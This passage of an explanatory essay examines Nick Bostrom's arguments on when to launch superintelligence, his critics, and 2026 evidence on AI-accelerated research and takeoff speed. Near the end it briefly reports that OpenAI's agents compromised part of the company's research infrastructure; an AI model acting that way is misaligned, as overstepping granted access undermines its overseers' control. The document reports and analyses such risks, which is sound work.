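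The plan also may not reveal much about Bostrom's forecast because someone who gave even odds to an overnight takeoff would still do well to plan for the slower half of the possibilities, where planning can help. The months-long pause fits within a moderate takeoff, which the 2014 book already counted among the likely kinds. But Bostrom has shifted his focus from the case in which people get no second chance, which he emphasized in the book, to the one in the paper, in which they get several.

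### Critics of the paper

Häggström ranks Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI, and the paper shocked him. He reads it as a case for accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He grants that Bostrom still considers extinction by AI likely enough to worry about. But he objects to how much risk the paper treats as worth taking, and points out that in some of its cases immediate launch comes out best even at a 95% chance of catastrophe.

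Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and falling back on a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that it should hurry if only living people count. Bostrom does write that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a practical conclusion, and a policymaker will remember the slogan better than the disclaimer. Häggström's charge is fair to that extent, though his title fits only the first half of the slogan.

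Häggström also objects that the paper does not discuss consent, which he finds elitist. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A calculation of what would benefit people can't replace their permission, just as a surgeon's good statistics can't replace a patient's. Bostrom gave a partial answer when a reader made a similar point online. He said that the patient presumably makes the final decision in the surgery analogy, and that one can still work out the tradeoffs to inform it. His answer leaves open how eight billion people would make that decision together.

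The most common objection in that online discussion was to the person-affecting view. Several readers thought that it fixed the conclusion in advance, because a generation that cares only about itself will take large risks to avoid dying. One compared it to analyzing what a sociopath should do. Bostrom replied that he would argue neither that the view is correct nor that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight alongside other moral theories, and that it is worth working out what each theory implies separately. He had done this in earlier papers for the opposite view, which takes all future generations into account.

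He also argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if all possible future people counted equally. His critic agreed, but answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. The critic's argument is stronger, because almost anyone would call it a disaster if the whole world became infertile, even if everyone now alive had a long and happy life.

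The results change a lot if people accept a small loss for the sake of later generations. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for this purpose. With a 50% starting risk and a 10% yearly reduction, the launch moves from 9.4 years away to about 19.6, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly around its peak, so a longer delay can greatly reduce the risk while taking only a modest amount of life expectancy from people now living. The paper's short delays depend on the assumption that they would give up none.

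Another reader objected to the 97% threshold. The reader argued that, in terms of life expectancy, a 97% chance that everyone dies is the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. He said the calculation shows only where life expectancy stops rising, and that he built the later models because this one leaves out so much. He added that there may be moral reasons to distinguish a lottery in which somebody actively kills people from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers match.

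Some of the technical complaints were weaker. One reader suspected that the model would postpone the launch forever, because rerunning it each year would always give the same answer, to wait three more years. That doesn't happen, because the risk falls during each year of waiting and the remaining wait gets a year shorter. Another reader thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and wrote that a million or a billion would make immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. The figure matters for the break-even calculation but has almost no effect in the timing formula. With a 50% starting risk and a 10% yearly reduction, an unlimited lifespan shortens the wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1.

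A more serious gap is that the model treats death as the worst possible result. Several readers pointed out that a few powerful people who controlled an AI might leave everyone else in permanent servitude, or worse. Bostrom notes that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, so the tolerable risk of misalignment could be even higher than the tolerable risk of extinction. But if survival could be worse than death, the tolerable risk of misalignment might instead be lower.

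Readers also asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom agreed that progress in medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would make a longer wait worthwhile. He suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up research on aging, which he counted as another reason to place any pause as late as possible. If such research halved the death rate, the 9.4-year wait would become 15.3 years. In the paper, Bostrom doubts that this would happen quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. A slower takeoff would leave more time for that, which would weaken his case for hurrying.

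## Whether Bostrom has changed position on the danger

Others thought Bostrom had switched sides on the danger of AI before Häggström did. The idea dates from November 2023, when the last fifth of Bostrom's UnHerd interview spread online without the rest.

### The overshoot remark

When Read asked about the best case for AI, Bostrom said the upsides were enormous and that it would be "tragic" if people never developed advanced AI. In the past year or so he had begun to worry that the new attention to the risks might "overshoot". AI could become so stigmatized that nobody dared to say anything good about it, possibly leading to a permanent ban. He thought this was unlikely, but he was not confident that public alarm would stop at a useful level, because "people like to move in herds". He also thought a civilization that put AI off for a thousand years would probably not stay on track that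 long, since something else, perhaps synthetic biology, might wipe it out first.

He also said that AI was "more dangerous than most people have realised" and that the best level of concern was "slightly greater than what we currently have".

UnHerd's edited text leaves out an exchange that later caused much of the excitement. Read asked Bostrom whether he regretted his focus on risk. He began with "Yeah" and then said the problem had been neglected for decades, with about 10,000 people building AI and "five or something" thinking about how to control it. Now that others recognized the problem, he said, there was less need to add to the "concern bucket". This defends his earlier focus, so the "yeah" may have been just a way to start the sentence.

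### How people took it

Jordan Chase-Young posted a long partial transcript on Twitter and announced that Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk". The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the post on his blog with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist." Cowen was referring to the investor Peter Thiel, who had called Bostrom the Antichrist more than once. Another commentator, Louis Anslow, said Bostrom had "broken ranks".

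The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, replied that roughly the first 80% of the interview was almost entirely about existential risk. He called Chase-Young's introduction "highly misleading", though not quite a lie. He also noted that about ten minutes in, Bostrom said he still expected a fast takeoff, at least relative to general expectations. So in late 2023 Bostrom still held one of the main premises of his 2014 argument that AI is dangerous.

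Others who feared AI had already said that never building it would be a disaster. Rob Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and whose leaders are among the most pessimistic people in the field. In June 2022, Bensinger wrote that they thought "humanity never builds AGI" would be the worst catastrophe in history. He disagreed with Bostrom about the odds, however, and thought underreaction was "hugely more likely, and hugely more costly" than overreaction.

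Bostrom had two reasons for taking a permanent ban seriously. He imagined attitudes continuing to shift for several more years as fast as they had over the previous one. He also feared that AI tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship might lock in whatever opinion was orthodox in five or ten years, so that a hostile consensus could never fade. The second reason is stronger because bans don't usually last forever, and it explains how this one could. But Bensinger seems to have been right about the odds. 2023 was an exceptional year to extrapolate from, and by July 2026, according to Shortform, Bostrom himself doubted that even voluntary slowdowns were feasible, which suggests that the world was not close to a permanent ban.

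### What he has said since

In *Deep Utopia*, published in March 2024, Bostrom (2024) asked what people would do with their lives if superintelligence went well and made human labor obsolete. His web page for the book contrasts it with *Superintelligence*, which "focused on what might happen if AI development goes wrong". *Deep Utopia* supposes that people have already solved the problems in *Superintelligence*, but does not predict that they will. He told WIRED that year that the dangers were now getting much more attention, but that thinking about where success would lead had stayed superficial.

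He was more explicit on Spencer Greenberg's podcast *Clearer Thinking*. In the transcript that accompanies The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he lists aligning AI, governing its use, and treating digital minds ethically as unsolved problems. He says the book "just brackets all of that" because somebody ought to ask what comes afterwards, even though people should spend most of their time making sure they get there.

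Greenberg also asked whether language models had considerably changed Bostrom's view of AI since 2014. "I haven't changed my mind," Bostrom said, except that he could now see more detail. He was a little surprised that the models were so humanlike and that a user could get better work out of one by giving it a pep talk. The question was about AI in general, so his answer is only indirect evidence of what he thought about the risk.

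People kept asking whether Bostrom had changed his position on the danger. The writer Robert Wright spent almost eight minutes of a July 2024 conversation on "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?", according to the chapter list in the NonZero Newsletter (2024). In May 2026 Bostrom described himself to WIRED as a "fretful optimist". That November he told a16z, the venture capital firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, that his underlying views on risk had not changed. Andreessen, a prominent critic of warnings about AI, had published only "FFS" in response to the 2023 remarks.

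Bostrom knows his own opinions best, but people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, so his older writings are a better check on whether he has changed position than his memory is.

### What he wrote in 2003 and 2014

Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* describes his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence as "a striking evolution in his thinking". It contrasts the paper's argument that the status quo is deadly too with the "notably precautionary stance" of his earlier work. But Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) ended by recommending developing superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible."

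He gave nearly the same reason for moving quickly then as he gave UnHerd twenty years later. He argued that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its risks anyway. A successful superintelligence could then protect them from other dangerous technologies. If nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive both. In 2023 he added synthetic biology to these dangerous technologies.

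To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology each carry a 10% risk of extinction and superintelligence carries 30%. If superintelligence comes last, the chance of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 57%. If it comes first and removes the other two risks, the chance is 70%. But hurrying leaves less time to make AI safe, and if that raises the risk from AI above about 43%, the overall chance of survival is lower than if superintelligence had come last.

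Bostrom acknowledged to Read that people need time to prepare for AI, which complicates the argument. A reader of *Bostrom Goes Unheard* pointed out that there may be safer protections against engineered plagues or runaway nanotechnology, such as colonies in space, and that only the protection AI adds to these should count in its favor. It may also be impossible to develop superintelligence before the other dangerous technologies. Bostrom told Greenberg that if some invention does destroy the world, it will probably be something made possible by "intermediate levels of AI", such as a tool for designing biological weapons. In that case, work toward superintelligence would bring forward one of the risks that superintelligence is supposed to remove.

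The 2003 argument for speed was about total risk and did not count the people who would die during a delay, but Bostrom discussed the losses from delay elsewhere. In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that each year's delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible happy lives. He concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should still put safety ahead of speed, because losing the whole future would be far worse than reaching it late. He thought those with a person-affecting view should accept "a modified version" of this conclusion. In "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", an allegory about aging, he imagined what his homepage calls "a most vicious Dragon that ate thousands of people every day".

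He connected those deaths to AI in *Superintelligence*. In a subsection of the strategy chapter titled "The person-affecting perspective favors speed", he points out that nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century by default, which gives them a reason to accept risky technologies that might save them. The central premise of the 2026 paper therefore already appeared, briefly, in the 2014 book. He also did not think the world would be better off without superintelligence. When a reader asked whether the rewards of AI outweighed the risk, Bostrom (2014) answered in *Science AMA Series* that it would be "bad news" to discover that superintelligence was physically impossible.

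A permanent ban on superintelligence would also count as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, even if nobody died of it. He told Read that every path to a really great future runs through superintelligence, so never building it would rule out such a future.

The best-known line in Bostrom's 2014 book compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, he said that one of his aims had been to draw attention to an existential risk that people should take seriously. Faggella (2015), in *Existential Risks Now to Yield AI Enrichment, Not Destruction*, credited the book with covering AI's "enormous potential" to enrich society, but observed that the risk seemed to take up much of Bostrom's attention. The balance between the two has since shifted a great deal, as Bostrom himself says. Another warning was more useful when almost nobody was working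 on the dangers than it is now, so he could change what he writes about without changing his estimate of the risk.

### No probability for AI catastrophe

Bostrom seems never to have published an estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which people in the field call p(doom), so it is hard to say whether his estimate has changed. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine this probability.

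The closest thing to a published figure is a minimum for all causes of existential disaster combined, including AI, war and nanotechnology. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, recalled that in 2002 he had called it misguided to put the chance of such a disaster this century below 25%. The figure doesn't show how much of the total he assigned to AI.

Secondhand accounts disagree about how dangerous Bostrom thought AI was around the time of his 2014 book. Kathleen Miles reported in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* that he thought the catastrophic outcome more likely than the good one, but someone who followed his talks remembers him putting the risk below 50% in a lecture on the book. Miles was paraphrasing and the other account is from memory, so neither is a sound basis for measuring a change.

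According to a listener's paraphrase, Bostrom told the podcaster Liv Boeree at about the time *Deep Utopia* came out that his estimate of doom had gone up, at least when risks beyond AI were included. In the same account, he said slow and medium takeoffs had become more credible to him relative to fast ones. Overall danger can rise even if takeoff is somewhat slower, for instance if AI helps people make weapons before it becomes superintelligent. His remark about doom still suggests that he hasn't stopped worrying.

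Bostrom is generally reluctant to give probabilities. When Greenberg asked how likely humanity was to invent something that would destroy it, Bostrom said he didn't know the exact probability. Asked for the chance that we live in a simulation, he said, "I tend to punt on giving an actual number." The risks of up to 99% in the 2026 paper are inputs to its calculations, not his own estimates.

With AI, it is also unclear what counts as doom. Bostrom told Greenberg that an AI transition could leave a transformed world whose value people would dispute, so the probability of doom depends partly on a moral judgment. One reader of *Bostrom Goes Unheard* noted that someone could consistently put existential catastrophe at 90% and human extinction at only 30%, if they thought AI would probably take over the future but leave people a small part of it. Two forecasters with very different p(doom) estimates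 might therefore expect much the same events.

### How long he thinks people should wait

His advice on timing has changed more visibly. In 2014 he told Miles that a sane and well-coordinated humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to proceed safely. It would "maybe wait another generation or two" in case it had overlooked a flaw, then build superintelligence and "reap immense benefit". In 2026 he suggested reaching AGI quickly and then pausing, often for only months or a few years. If a generation is 25 years, then at the death rate he assumes in the 2026 paper, about 46% of people now alive would die during one extra generation of waiting and 71% during two.

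The two recommendations concern somewhat different questions. In 2014 Bostrom described what an ideal humanity would do, while the 2026 paper considers only people alive today. But he also favored a brief slowdown when he spoke to Joe Rogan, and Shortform doesn't mention him limiting that view to people alive today. So his preferred delay seems to have become much shorter. It is now closer to his advice from 2003 than to what he told Miles.

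He doubts, much as before, that anyone can carry out a delay. He told Miles that "we do not have the ability to pause" and that trying to change the overall pace of computer science or chip manufacturing would probably be futile. He wanted more people to work on controlling AI, which by his count had about six full-time researchers.

Shorter timelines probably explain much of the change in his advice. In 2014 he thought that if superintelligence didn't arrive until the second half of the century, there might be time to raise a generation of cognitively enhanced people who would be better able to solve the control problem. He thought this would probably start with embryo selection, but an embryo selected in 2026 would not be an adult until 2044. The 2026 plan instead relies on AGI to help with the safety work, which makes a long wait before AGI much less useful.

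## What AI progress up to late 2026 says about takeoff speed

In 2014 Bostrom had no data on how hard it would be to improve an AI near human level, or on how much of that work the AI could do itself. By late 2026 there was some data, because OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI agents carry out, and outside groups had measured how far new models depart from earlier trends.

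These agents still need people to direct their research, so the figures cover the period leading up to Bostrom's takeoff, or at most its first months. Gradual progress in that period can still precede a fast takeoff, because growth in his worked example stays ordinary until the crossover, when AI starts contributing more to its own improvement than everyone else does. The figures can still show whether the feedback loop has started and how strong it is so far.

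### How much research the agents do

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. In the sequel, the company estimated that in October, working without human help, its coding agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

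For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent sort past tasks by how long they would have taken a person and judge whether each had succeeded. Tasks with unknown or uncertain outcomes were left out. OpenAI updated the method for November and warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Some of the rise from 23% to 46% could therefore come from people learning which tasks suit an agent. The figures also exclude most of the work of deciding what to study. In September, high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what the agents produced.

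A research project is a long chain of such tasks. The ability to run a whole project unaided could therefore appear quite suddenly even if success on single tasks rises steadily, as with the ten-digit numbers that a model must get entirely right.

If agents did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at the usual pace, research would go ten times as fast. At 99%, it would go a hundred times as fast. Most of the speedup comes from automating the last few percent, which is one reason slow and uneven progress up to that point is weak evidence about what happens afterwards.

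Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a different measure, the share of research and development that AI leads. An AI leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind these figures, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the upward trend.

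People still seem to supply most of the ideas. According to The Rundown AI, the OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report said the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed came from people, but the company's Codex agent had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Whether the research is going faster

Agents could do a lot of work without speeding up AI progress. The best evidence that they do speed it up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing employees, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

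According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

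Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. The benchmark estimate is public, but most of the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are not.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimated how much more research labor a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Part of any gain in capability comes from growth in the computing power used for training, which hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast because of AI. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, and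 a two- to threefold speedup needs four to nine times the labor. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold increase in research labor.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelvefold, which fits, but staff estimates deserve little weight. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of model use at the company was weak evidence, partly because people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

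Whether Anthropic has reached the crossover depends on whether AI's contribution is measured by progress or by labor. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it accounts for about 38% of current progress (0.72 of 1.9), which is less than half. If it has multiplied research labor by ten, it supplies 90% of the labor. Bostrom defined the crossover by effort, which supports using the labor measure, but he did not say how to divide credit when a person chooses the problem and an agent does the work. He also counted the effort of the rest of the world. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

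Bostrom's worked example offers a test. At the crossover, the system's effort equals everyone else's, so growth runs at twice the old trend, which is about where METR put Anthropic. In the example, the pace reaches three times the old trend after 7.5 months, five times after 12 and nine times after 15. If the crossover was in October 2026, the pace would reach three times the old trend around June 2027 and five times around October 2027. Growth like that would favor a takeoff of months. If the pace instead stayed at twice the old trend, with capability doubling every nine months, a thousandfold gain would take seven and a half years. A takeoff of days would require the pace to multiply between one training run and the next, and nothing in the 2026 figures resembles that.

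Doubling the pace again would be harder than the last doubling. On Cotra's assumptions, going from twice the old pace to four times would take roughly five times as much labor, or about 50 times what the human staff could supply alone, even if ideas didn't get harder to find. But the amount of labor is growing quickly. OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in mid-August and, according to The Rundown AI, 5.7 per researcher in October. It is unclear how much of that time produces anything useful, since the same researchers complained of "AI slop".

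### How large the jumps have been

Bostrom's most abrupt scenario, in which AI is missing only one key insight, requires capability to leap far above its trend. The clearest measured jump of 2026 was in computer hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected organizations, because the company considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release.

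*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most test whether a model can write an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

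This counts as a jump because even the low end of the interval is above the trend. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and described a similar pattern in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, finding "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organizations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

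A seven-month lead over the trend is tiny compared with the jump in Bostrom's 2014 book, which would take an AI from below human level to radically above it. If capability doubles every 18 months, as in his worked example, a model seven months ahead of trend is 31% more capable than expected. A model a thousand times more capable than expected would be fifteen years ahead.

The jump may also have an ordinary cause. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that Mythos was on trend given its size and the time that had passed, although the renewed ability to build larger models was "effectively a trend break". A developer needs more computing power for a jump of that sort and can't repeat it the following week, whereas Bostrom's missing insight would need no new chips. An early version of Mythos Preview had also scored close to GPT-5.5, so part of what the public saw as one leap had happened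 in stages inside the company.

If a model were several years' worth of progress ahead of its predecessor despite being trained with about the same computing power, that would be good evidence for a takeoff of days. If each new model beat the trend by more than the one before, that would point to months. If later models fall back toward the old trend, the jump was a one-time gain and years look more likely. Mythos Preview alone isn't enough to distinguish the last two cases, but GPT-5.5 was also above the trend, which is some reason to suspect that the trend itself was bending upward.

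A single index can also miss a jump. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it has fallen at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't reflect the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A sudden advance at that stage would not show up in the loss.

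### Whether one developer is pulling away

On Epoch AI's hacking index, Mythos Preview was about four months further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true gap could be close to zero or most of a year. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that the gap between the best proprietary models and the best open ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. That figure dates from late 2025, before Mythos Preview, and measures the lead over open models, not over the leader's closest rival.

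Gaps of this length fall within the range of Bostrom's Cold War examples. They would be decisive in a takeoff lasting days, could be decisive in one lasting months, and would matter much less in one lasting a decade.

They don't show which of these is coming, because a lag in months can stay constant while the leader pulls rapidly ahead in capability, as it does under Bostrom's runaway equation. The gap in capability at a given moment should widen before such a takeoff. A constant gap on a good index would favor a takeoff of years, while a gap that doubled every few months would favor a much faster one.

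METR found that progress since October 2025 was 1.4 times the earlier rate when it included models from all developers, and 1.9 times for Anthropic alone. If both numbers are right, Anthropic gains on the field each year by about half a year of progress at the earlier rate. However, METR gave two more mundane explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

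The leader can also use its best model before anyone else, since labs can use new models internally before releasing them, as The Rundown AI noted. If AI speeds up research, a company with a three-month head start does its next three months of research with better tools. But ideas leak, which reduces this advantage. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers, which suggests that knowing its methods would help rivals catch up.

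### The forecast of an explosion in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, rewrote its forecasts in response to METR's assessment. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines than before. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

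They reasoned from METR's numbers. A doubled pace, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI, implies that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They then projected several trends forward:

| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speedup reported by staff, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
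| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Their own full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all describe much the same company in the same year. Some use METR's figure of 1.7, and others use Anthropic's own figures and staff reports. The earliest date comes from a model that had just made a bad prediction. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 by November 2026, so the forecasters were keeping its rarest runs and using them to predict what would happen next. They said they were not sure what had gone wrong with the model. When they also required the runs to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the predicted arrival moved later.

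If they are right about 2027, AI would go from replacing the best researchers to outdoing experts at nearly everything in perhaps a year or less. Bostrom would call that speed moderate, although this period covers only part of the takeoff as he defines it. Cotra's naive extrapolation goes further, reaching superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding.

The philosopher Toby Ord had argued in July 2026 that self-improvement probably would not set off an explosion. Whether one expects it to depends largely on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Bostrom called recalcitrance. Cotra's assumptions make this easy to see. Let capability I start at 1, and let AI supply research labor in proportion to I. If labor counts for half of research and computing power for experiments stays fixed, AI's contribution grows as the square root of I. Let the difficulty of each further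 percentage gain grow as I^b. Capability then grows at a yearly rate of I^(½ − b), starting at 100% a year, compounded continuously. A thousandfold gain takes this long:

| How fast ideas get harder (b) | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 years |
| 0.25 | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 | 6.9 years |
| 0.75 | 18 years |
| 1 | 61 years |

Growth keeps accelerating into an explosion if b is below 0.5, but slows if b is above 0.5, even though AI does ever more of the research. More chips would shorten all of these times, and delays for training each new model would lengthen the shortest ones. None of the rows shows a takeoff lasting only days. With b at 0, growth would have to start about a hundred times faster for takeoff to finish in a week.

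METR's finding does not settle the value of b. Anthropic kept up a faster pace for a year, so the growing difficulty of finding new ideas had not yet cancelled out the extra labor. But part of that labor came from giving agents more computing power, which a company can't increase without limit. A better test would be whether the pace keeps rising after growth in agent use slows. If it does, the AI Futures Project's reasoning becomes much stronger. Ord's conclusion becomes more plausible if the pace falls back toward its old rate while agents do nearly all the work.

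Both sides are also forecasting what happens if nobody interferes. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its dates, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, as the Associated Press reported in the Altoona Mirror's *Research group* (2026). OpenAI has already slowed some of its own work on a smaller scale. After its agents compromised part of its research infrastructure in July, it paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks, and in August it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra. In the week after the August restrictions, chip use for Astra-class experiments fell by 59%, but researchers used the freed chips for other models, which made up about 85% of the drop.
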